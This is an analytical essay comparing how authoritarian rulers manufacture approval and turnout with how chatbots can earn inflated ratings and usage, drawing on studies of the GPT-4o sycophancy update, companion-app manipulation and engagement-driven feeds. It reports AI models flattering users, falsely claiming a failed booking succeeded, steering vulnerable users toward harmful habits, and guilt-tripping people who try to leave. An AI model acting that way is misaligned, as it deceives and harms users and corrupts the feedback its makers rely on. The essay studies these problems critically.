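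Neither finding shows why people approve of such rulers, because a government that had frightened everyone years ago could also stop killing people and talk about wages. The theory predicts, more specifically, that people who know more about politics should be harder to fool. Guriev and Treisman tested this with the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They used higher education as a rough stand-in for membership of the elite.

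Where the press was free, people with and without higher education gave similar answers about whether the media had a lot of freedom. Where the government censored the press, less educated people were more likely to say it did, by up to almost 8 percentage points. Highly educated people also approved less of their leaders than other people did in authoritarian countries, but about as much or slightly more in well-established democracies. General unhappiness doesn't explain their lower approval, because highly educated people in non-democracies were more satisfied with their lives than other people.

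The gaps are modest, and a degree is a poor measure of what someone knows about the government. Educated people may want different policies than other people do, or be more or less willing to criticise the president to a pollster. The answers about the media are better evidence than the answers about approval, because whether the press is free is largely a matter of fact.

Another result fits the theory well. In *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) found that rulers who censored covertly tended to have higher approval, but that ratings fell when citizens recognised the censorship. The same drop occurs in the simplified example when q rises to 1. The finding is a correlation, though, and people who already dislike a ruler may be quicker to notice censorship.

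Russia fits the description less well than it did in 2019. A government that jails the deputy chair of an anti-war party a month before an election is making little effort to appear gentle. Guriev and Treisman allowed for such a change, suggesting that Turkey may have returned to open dictatorship after the failed coup of 2016.

### When people want a strongman

Some rulers may be popular because people know roughly what they are getting and want it. *A “Perfect Dictatorship?”* (Matovski, 2021) studies electoral autocracies, which hold unfair multiparty elections. They tend to arise after a country's worst crises. People who have lived through civil conflict or economic collapse may no longer trust liberal democracy, but they don't want an unchecked dictator either. A tough leader who has to keep winning elections can seem the least bad choice. Matovski says the most prominent catchphrase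 of Egypt's current government has been "At least we are not Syria!"

Matovski's strongest argument is that Fujimori and Chávez beat established parties before they controlled the police, the treasury or state television, so propaganda and repression can't explain how they first won. Most electoral autocracies today began with leaders who came to power democratically and then dismantled democracy bit by bit.

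Popularity can also survive obvious failure. In Mexico, 76 percent of voters rated the ruling party poorly on the economy more than a decade before it lost power in 2000. During the 1990s, up to 57 percent of those most dissatisfied with its performance still planned to vote for it. These voters knew the government was doing badly, but Guriev and Treisman could reply that the party had also shaped what voters heard about the opposition, so they may have known the truth about only one side.

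According to Matovski, manipulation can turn a majority into a landslide, and popularity makes it easier to get away with, but the governments that rely on it most tend to be the weakest. Matovski also argues that a strongman who restores order stops being necessary, so such leaders need new crises to justify their rule. In that case, people's wish for protection could be sincere even if the government had exaggerated or caused the danger.

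### Telling the two kinds of popularity apart

Comparing a ruler's popularity before and after the government takes over the media can help separate the explanations. High approval beforehand suggests the ruler had an appeal of their own. If approval rises afterwards while life gets no better, control of information is a more likely cause. The two explanations can both apply to the same ruler. Fujimori won an election as an outsider, and his intelligence chief later bribed television stations.

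Repression should put off supporters who took the leader for a capable democrat, but those who voted for a strong hand may not mind censorship, and may like the leader more for being harsh. *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* found that in informational autocracies, more repression went with lower approval, which favours the view that supporters thought they were backing a capable democrat. But it also found that dictators, unlike democratic leaders, gained approval when people felt safe, as Matovski's theory would lead us to expect.

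A better test would be an experiment in which researchers gave randomly chosen citizens free access to uncensored news for a year, then compared their views with everyone else's. If 70 percent of the comparison group approved of the ruler but only 50 percent of those with access did, about 20 points of the ruler's approval would depend on what people hadn't been told, and would be manufactured even if people meant it sincerely. The other 50 points would be harder to call manufactured, although a year of independent news might not undo decades of propaganda.

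The same question works for a chatbot's ratings: would users still approve of an answer if they knew what was wrong with it?

### How a model learns to please

Imagine a question whose honest answer is unwelcome, such as whether a weak business plan is any good. A chatbot gives a frank answer 90 percent of the time and an agreeable but misleading one 10 percent of the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of the frank answers and 70 percent of the agreeable ones. The company then trains the next version to imitate the answers that got a thumbs-up. If s is the share of answers that are agreeable, then

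new s = 0.7s / (0.7s + 0.6(1 − s))

The company repeats this with each new version:

| Rounds of training | Agreeable answers | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 34% | 63% |
| 20 | 71% | 67% |
| 30 | 92% | 69% |

Approval goes up every time, and every click is sincere. Nobody at the company decided to make the model mislead people about their business plans. The formula doesn't include the quality of the answers, so it would give the same result if the agreeable answers were excellent. A company that looked only at the last column would think it was making steady progress.

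Real training is more complicated and usually combines ratings with other signals. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 6 for how much users like it, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If liking has weight w and quality has the rest, then the flattering answer gets the higher reward when

6(1 − w) + 9w > 8(1 − w) + 6w

which simplifies to w > 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, training favours the frank answer, and at 0.5 it favours flattery. A fairly small change in how a company mixes its signals can therefore reverse what the model learns.

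### The GPT-4o update

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update included the new signal from users' clicks, fresher data, and a change to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

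The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests. None of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI later called its decision to trust users' ratings over the testers' doubts "the wrong call".

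The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers more seriously and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose between several personalities.

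This is good evidence that user ratings can favour a model its makers soon regard as a mistake, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change may have contributed. To measure the signal's effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested so strongly that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. They were not asking for the version from that April weekend, and some valued the model for its warmth or its help with creative writing. Organising a protest takes more effort than clicking a button, so their approval was surely sincere. But the protests can't show whether users liked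 the model because it had helped them or because it had told them what they wanted to hear.

The April update met part of the test for whether the comparison with elections carries over. OpenAI had power over what the model told people and had reason to want good ratings, and the ratings were misleading, at least about how the model behaved. But Montesinos knew what he was paying television stations to hide, while OpenAI seems to have misled itself along with its users. It withdrew the better-rated model within days of noticing the problem, which a company interested only in ratings would not have done. A company that now trained a model on raw clicks and advertised its approval rate would have less excuse, because OpenAI has published an account of what can go wrong.

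### Learning whom to fool

An overall approval rate can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

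In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This user was in much the same position as the public in Guriev and Treisman's theory, because the user had to judge the model's competence from what the model told them.

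In another setting, which resembled therapy, most of the simulated users disliked replies that encouraged a harmful habit, but 2 percent liked them. The researchers had described that 2 percent as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Training on approval would favour this, as a calculation shows. Suppose 98 percent of users approve of good advice 70 percent of the time and bad advice 10 percent. The other 2 percent approve of good advice 40 percent of the time and bad advice 90 percent.

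| What the model does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone bad advice | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone good advice | 69.4% |
| Gives only the 2 percent bad advice | 70.4% |

Targeting earns the highest rating, but only by one percentage point, so a company would see a slight improvement and have little reason to investigate. If it had a million users, 20,000 would get dangerous advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users. Adding conventional safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model relied more on talking people out of their trips, which was harder to detect.

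The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers chose what those users would like, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The gullible users' descriptions also made them easy to recognise, although the result held when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. The model is small and old by the standards of 2026, but larger models of the time, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar problems. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

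### What real users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They asked whether a conversation could "disempower" users, meaning lead them to false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't really their own, or actions at odds with their values. In one typical case, a chatbot confirmed someone's belief that the government was persecuting them. In another, it wrote a person's messages to a romantic partner word for word.

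An AI model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a check against human ratings, the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones on a four-level scale more than 95 percent of the time. Only 0.076 percent of conversations had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, but that would be 76,000 a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 percent of those about software.

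The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the previous year or so. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true for all three kinds of risk and every subject.

Where there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average if the user had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, but above average if the user had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues point out that people in the first group had often expressed regret, while those in the second may not have known that anything was wrong. Guriev and Treisman found a similar pattern with censorship, where approval fell once people noticed it. But regret was one of the signs the classifier used to identify harm, so the low ratings for regretful conversations are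 unsurprising.

People also choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A person in distress might rate a chatbot highly because it was kind, not because it agreed with them.

Companies often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as the reward, so high ratings for risky conversations don't automatically produce a risky model. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, they generated 32 answers and had it pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to be disempowering as answers chosen at random. The model seems to have removed most of the bias in users' ratings, but it didn't select against disempowering answers.

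### Experiments on flattery

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized experiments that tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person whom most Reddit commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

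In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. People who had chatted live with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the comparison group did, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Among those who had only read about a dispute, the differences were 62 and 28 percent.

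A 9 percent preference is moderate, but the business-plan example shows how repeated training can turn such a preference into a strong habit. It is harder to say whether people in the live chats were wrong to like the agreeable chatbot, because the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have been right. The first experiment largely avoids this problem because commenters had already judged the dispute. Its participants preferred sycophancy just as much.

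Cheng and colleagues also compared advice from 11 AI models with human advice. The models' answers endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people's did. In a sample of 2,000 Reddit posts where commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models' answers cleared the writer of fault in 51 percent of cases on average. The Decoder describes one user who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human commenter wrote that the missing bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply included the line "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable."

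A later version of the research, published in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and a similar figure of 49 percent for the models. But the 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and most companies have since released new ones, so the figure doesn't show how sycophantic chatbots are at the end of 2026. The Claude conversations from December 2025 are more recent, but they were used to measure a wider set of risks and come from only one company. People's liking for flattery will probably change more slowly than the models, so any company that trains on ratings still has to guard against it.

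### When a product should please people

A company might reply that products are supposed to please people. Nobody calls a restaurant's popularity manufactured just because the chef has learned what diners like. Much of what people want from a chatbot is similar, such as a bedtime story, a friendly tone or some encouragement before an exam. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone else's judgement isn't harmful in itself, and that high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer.

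This argument is good when users can judge what they are getting. Diners can taste the food, and someone who asks for a funny poem knows whether they laughed. But the argument is much weaker when people ask because they can't judge for themselves. For example, the user whose ticket was never booked is satisfied until they get to the airport.

If we ask whether users would still approve if they knew what was wrong, we don't have to decide for them what they ought to like. Someone who wanted a pep talk would probably be happy to learn that they got one, but someone about to put their savings into the business plan would not. Offering a choice of personalities also helps, because someone who picks a flattering chatbot knows what they have chosen.

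A company could test this directly by showing some users both a frank and an agreeable answer to their question, having an expert explain any errors, and asking which answer they would have wanted. It could also ask people for a second rating a month after they got advice. Later ratings would reflect the failed booking and some of the bad business plans. They would be less useful when a chatbot had convinced someone of a conspiracy, because that person might be just as pleased a month later. The company would still need someone to check the answers to factual questions.

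Even fully informed users can't speak for everyone their chatbot affects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the agreeable chatbot made people less willing to apologise. Some of these users might have preferred it even after hearing the case against it, but the friends they owed apologies to didn't rate the conversations.

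## Does heavy use show that people approve?

A thumbs-up records an opinion, even if the opinion rests on a mistake, but engagement metrics, like turnout, record only that people took part. Anyone interpreting them has to guess why, and governments tend to assume approval. After low turnout in the first round of Iran's 2024 presidential election, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, expressed disappointment and described participation as support for the Islamic Republic's system. OpenAI made a similar but milder inference when it treated return visits as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful.

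### Why people vote without a real choice

People may vote in an election the ruler can't lose out of duty rather than fear. Reuter (2019) reports in *Civic Duty and Voting under Autocracy* that most Russian voters feel an ethical obligation to vote. Reuter thinks this duty comes more from reverence for the state than from belief in democracy. Because the ruling party and the state are hard to tell apart in a country like Russia, people who dislike the party tend to revere the state less and feel less duty to vote.

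In the 2016 parliamentary election, turnout was 12 percentage points higher among United Russia's supporters than among supporters of opposition parties, according to the University of Helsinki's summary of a talk by Reuter. Suppose a district has 500 government supporters and 500 opponents, and 50 percent of the supporters vote but only 38 percent of the opponents do. The government wins 57 percent of the vote without threatening anyone or tampering with ballots.

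Duty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some supporters may have had a boss who checked whether they voted, and some opponents surely stayed at home because they saw no point in voting. A government can also teach people that voting is a duty. The Russians whom the Communist Party drilled into voting after the war kept the habit for decades, so their sense of duty may be sincere and still partly result from that early pressure.

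Others vote because their neighbours expect it, or because they are fairly content. In one survey in Cameroon, 70 percent of respondents expected the ruling party to win, yet 65 percent said their vote made a difference. One woman there said she voted for the ruling party because people could eat and sleep and there was no war.

Opponents have a harder decision. Voting, even against the government, adds to the turnout that it will present as consent, but staying at home gives up what may be their only safe way to oppose it. One argument for voting anyway is that authoritarian governments sometimes lose elections, which are the second most common way such regimes end, after coups. An election also lets opponents act together on the same day without organising it themselves. A strong opposition result can deprive the government of a supermajority or control of a city. Even when opponents have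 no hope of winning, voting keeps up the habit of choosing leaders and is a way to assert that rulers have to earn their power.

This argument applies only to elections with some real competition and some doubt about the result, so it fails for contests like Iraq's in 2002, where officials reported 100 percent turnout. It also seems to fail for Russia's election of September 2026, with the anti-war party off the ballot and millions of suspicious votes, although opponents could still spoil their ballots. Where the argument does hold, a ballot that adds to the government's turnout may come from someone who went to the polls to defend democracy against that government. High turnout can therefore reflect contentment, duty, fear and defiance, and nobody can work out the proportions from the total.

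### Ways to hold on to a user

Heavy use of a chatbot can have several causes too. Some people use AI because their employer requires it, or because it comes switched on inside another product. Others start freely, but the chatbot then makes it harder to stop. Designers call manipulative or deceptive features "dark patterns". In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) sort 37 of them into five categories. They don't link the categories to particular metrics, but the likely effects are fairly clear:

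| Category | Examples | Figure it would tend to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Accounts that are hard to delete | Registered accounts |
| Misleading information | Overstated abilities, sycophancy | Thumbs-up ratings, return visits |
| Compromising autonomy for engagement | Prolonged conversations, game-like rewards | Time spent, messages sent |
| False social and emotional connection | Simulated vulnerability | Return visits, time spent |
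| Coercive monetisation | Pressured selling, bait-and-switch offers | Paying subscribers |

Joshi and colleagues took dark patterns that other researchers had described on websites, in games and elsewhere, and worked out which could apply to chatbots, so their list shows which patterns are possible, not how common they are. They also count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it.

### Manipulative goodbyes

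There is good evidence for one of these patterns. AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that people said goodbye before leaving in 12 to 23 percent of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app can therefore often tell when somebody is about to leave.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times on each app. On the five commercial apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others pleaded, ignored the goodbye or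 pretended to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so companion apps evidently don't have to use these tactics.

The audit doesn't prove that the companies planned these replies. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so a character may act like a clingy, jealous boyfriend because its creator wanted one. That explanation is less plausible for Replika, which offers each user a single companion and produced manipulative replies 31 percent of the time.

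To see whether the replies work, De Freitas and his colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered the goodbye with a randomly chosen reply, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

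| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one, but they don't seem to have enjoyed themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. One person wrote "Are you threatening me?", and a company that measures engagement by counting messages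 would count that one too.

The hint is the most worrying of these replies because it kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit. A company that tested several replies and kept whichever produced the most use and the fewest complaints would choose the hint.

The effect is still small in absolute terms, at about 80 seconds. Some participants may have stayed because they were doing a paid task and weren't sure it was over. The tactic would raise time spent and messages sent, but it wouldn't by itself raise the number of daily active users, because a person who is trying to leave has already been counted that day. (The experiment didn't follow people to see whether they would have come back the next day.)

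Companion apps come close to passing the test for whether the election comparison applies. The companies control what the companion says, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay. The extra time people spend out of guilt or curiosity doesn't reflect a wish to be there. The companion resembles a colleague who nags people to vote, but it can only make its user feel guilty or curious, while the Russian mobiliser is backed by a manager who can sack employees.

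### Wanting it more and liking it less

People may also keep wanting a chatbot after they start to enjoy it less. Psychologists distinguish liking (the pleasure of an experience) from wanting (the urge to repeat it). The two usually go together, but someone addicted to gambling can keep wanting to gamble while enjoying it less.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation. They found a pattern in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that went with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and personal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to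 the five versions. Each person talked to theirs for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, and people never found the warm versions more helpful. Yet they felt about 6 points sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. The warm versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

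Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their feelings had changed. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2 percent, and 23.0 percent wanted the AI more while liking it less. The second figure isn't strong evidence by itself. About 68 percent wanted the AI more over time and 41 percent liked it less, so 28 percent would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is more convincing. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person wanted the AI more while liking it less. Among people who also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, it was about one in 11.

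The study measured wanting mostly by how sad people felt when a conversation ended, and much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The researchers also scheduled the conversations, so they couldn't see who would have come back unprompted. At the end, 44 percent of people took the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ on average.

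Even so, the results are a problem for any company that hopes to avoid the faults of thumbs-up ratings by counting return visits instead. Ratings from a first conversation would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later on. Return visits might not correct the mistake, because people could keep wanting to use the chatbot after their liking for it has faded.

### Using something you wish did not exist

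Some of the best evidence on use without approval comes from social media, not chatbots. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, and backed some answers with real money. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and 92 percent wanted some payment. By the usual economic reasoning, TikTok was making them better off.

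The researchers then asked students about leaving TikTok when fewer other students would be using it. The payment they wanted fell to $39, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. The average user was willing to pay to have everyone's account in the study switched off, including their own. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives the amounts users would pay, from a 2024 draft, as $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

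These answers don't contradict each other. Give a value of zero to a campus where nobody uses TikTok. Then for the average user

using TikTok along with everyone else = −$24

being the only one without it = −$24 − $55 = −$79

So people use TikTok because their alternative is worse, and they would pay to be rid of both. In a 2026 policy brief, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth call this a "product market trap" and identify fear of missing out as a key cause. Simpser's regional bosses, who back the president because they expect the other bosses to, could be in the same position.

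The amounts varied between drafts, and they come from students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than most people's do. Some students may also have wanted to switch off other people's accounts for those people's own good. But in the published version, as in earlier drafts, the apps' value is positive on the standard measure and negative once the harm to non-users is counted.

Talking to a chatbot is more private, so fear of missing out socially should matter less. But a product can trap its users without being a social network. In a survey of people who owned luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex, 44 percent said they would rather live in a world without them. Similarly, a student might wish that nobody wrote essays with AI, but use it because classmates do. The user count would then be a poor guide to whether students were glad the tool existed, but it would be manufactured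 only if the company had done something to create the pressure.

### Clicks against stated preferences

The other evidence from social media concerns what people see once they are on a platform. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts partly by predicting whether a user would reply, repost or linger. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten posts that this ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

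Overall, users preferred the posts that Twitter's ranking picked, but only by 0.06 standard deviations, which is barely noticeable. The political posts it picked expressed far more anger than the most recent ones, and users liked them less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would have counted it a success, despite the political posts that users said they wanted less.

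The study took a snapshot of each feed, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that followed people for two months and compared three feeds: one based on engagement, one in chronological order, and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third reduced toxic content without making people enjoy the platform less, so a site doesn't necessarily have to choose between reducing toxicity and keeping users happy.

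Chatbots don't usually rank posts, but they choose what to write, and a company could train one on how long people keep using it. The Twitter result is a reason to expect trouble if a company did this, though it can't show how much.

### What would people have done otherwise?

Use is evidence of approval only relative to a particular alternative. In the TikTok experiment, the same student approves of the app if the alternative is to quit alone, but disapproves if the alternative is for everyone to quit. An investor who wants to know whether students will keep using the app needs the first comparison, while a university that wants to know whether its students would be better off without it needs the second.

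For a companion app, the relevant alternative may be the same conversation with a plain goodbye at the end. Suppose people spend 20 minutes a day with a companion that pressures them to stay when they try to leave, and 18 minutes with one that doesn't. The pressure then accounts for 2 of the 20 minutes. The other 18 might still reflect a trap or a craving, but detecting that would require a different comparison.

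Turnout raises the same difficulty. Someone who votes out of duty does so voluntarily, since they would vote even if nobody were checking. But if they would also vote under a different government, their turnout is poor evidence that they like this one. An opponent who votes to defend democracy would presumably much rather vote in a fair election. A search for coerced voters would miss both people, even though neither has endorsed the ruler.

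### When use is good evidence

Usage figures are still useful evidence, because people's time is limited and they tend to go back to tools that help them. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, and what people say they want isn't always a better guide. When Milli and her colleagues rebuilt each feed from the posts that users said they wanted, it was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts from the other political side. Kirk's results are also less gloomy than the headline about wanting and liking, since nearly twice as many people came to like and want the AI more as came to want it more and like it less.

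Usage is most convincing as evidence of approval when people can check what they are getting and could easily do without it. A programmer can run the code a chatbot writes, and has little reason to return if it keeps failing, however charming the chatbot is. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot has no such check, and may find it hard to tell comfort from habit.

Paying for a product is better evidence of approval than using it, because someone who spends their own money each month when a free version or a rival is available has given something up for it. But people forget to cancel subscriptions, employers buy them for staff who never asked for them, and some of the patterns that Joshi and colleagues list exist to extract payments.

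Someone who switches chatbots may lose saved conversations and has to learn new habits, so they probably expect the new one to be better. Those who stay may prefer the old one, or they may just not want to bother moving. A company could therefore learn more about whether people really approve of its chatbot from the number of customers who left a rival and were still paying six months later than from its total number of users.

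## Where does the comparison with elections break down?

A customer can switch from one chatbot to another, but Russian voters who want a different government have to change the one they have or emigrate. This difference affects every mechanism in the comparison, because pressure and fear work badly on people who can easily leave.

### Leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyal people put off leaving and are more likely to complain first. Both are difficult or dangerous under a dictatorship, but a chatbot user can do either in a minute. A company whose approval scores rose while its product got worse should therefore soon lose customers.

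Many paying customers leave AI services. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used American card records to follow payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. Depending on the company, only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers were still paying after a year, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. At a steady rate, that is a loss of about 6 to 13 percent each month. Switching rose around major model releases, so at least some people seem to have left for something better.

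Data from PNC Bank seem to point the other way. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier", with little churn. Both findings could be right. A service that keeps 94 percent of its subscribers each month seems to have loyal customers, but it loses more than half of them in a year.

Only 2.9 percent of consumers in the card data paid for any of the four companies' services, and the records leave out free users and employers' accounts. Nordqvist (2026) also points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that some people who stopped paying may have come back later or paid another way.

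Surveys also include free users. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) ran a smaller survey in late 2025 and found that 82 percent of 170 active users had used at least two assistants in the past six months. They recruited mostly through technology forums, where people like trying new tools.

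Zou weighted the sample to resemble American AI users, but it probably still contains too many enthusiasts. A quarter of its ChatGPT users said they paid for the service themselves. If half of American adults use a chatbot, as a Pew survey cited in *Media Monitor* (2026) found, those paying users would be roughly a tenth of all adults, about four times the share Egan and colleagues found paying OpenAI. Ordinary users may well move between chatbots less than these surveys suggest.

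Some people can't easily stop using an AI assistant. An employee with a monthly query quota can stop only by changing jobs. In Zou's survey, 28 percent of paid plans for Microsoft's Copilot were personal purchases, and employers or schools provided the rest. The power to cancel those plans belongs to the employer or school, not the person who has to use the product.

Other users would lose a lot by leaving, including the conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files that Zou mentions. In early 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos and YouTube accounts. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) discusses this as a possible way to keep customers. The connection can be useful, but someone who stays because their photos are there hasn't endorsed Gemini's answers. Users attached to GPT-4o had a different problem when OpenAI removed it,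 because no rival offered that model. They protested instead of leaving, and the first time, OpenAI brought it back.

Hirschman also noticed that competition can fail when every firm's product has the same fault. Unhappy customers move from one firm to another, so each firm gains about as many as it loses and doesn't have much reason to improve. This could happen with flattery, which Cheng and colleagues found in many different models. The choice is also narrower than it looks, since ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. Users who don't realise that an answer was flattery have no reason to leave, and might even switch to a chatbot that flatters them more.

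An approval rate isn't corrected when dissatisfied users leave, either, because it then counts only the people who stayed. Awan and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it, and suggest that the dissatisfied users had already left.

A count of users can also hide many departures while the market is growing. ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users when its market share fell below half for the first time in June 2026 (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). According to the trade site VKTR, 1.5 million people switched from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had turned down over safety concerns. If that figure is right, the protest was large but involved only about 0.15 percent as many people as a billion users.

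So users' ability to leave gives them a stronger check on AI companies than Russian voters have on their government. It works best when users chose the product themselves and can see its faults.

### Force

A company can't jail a dissatisfied user, whereas a Russian court sentenced Lev Shlosberg to 11 years in prison a month before the 2026 election. Where critics can speak freely, other evidence soon contradicts an inflated approval score. For example, users complained openly about the flattering GPT-4o update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

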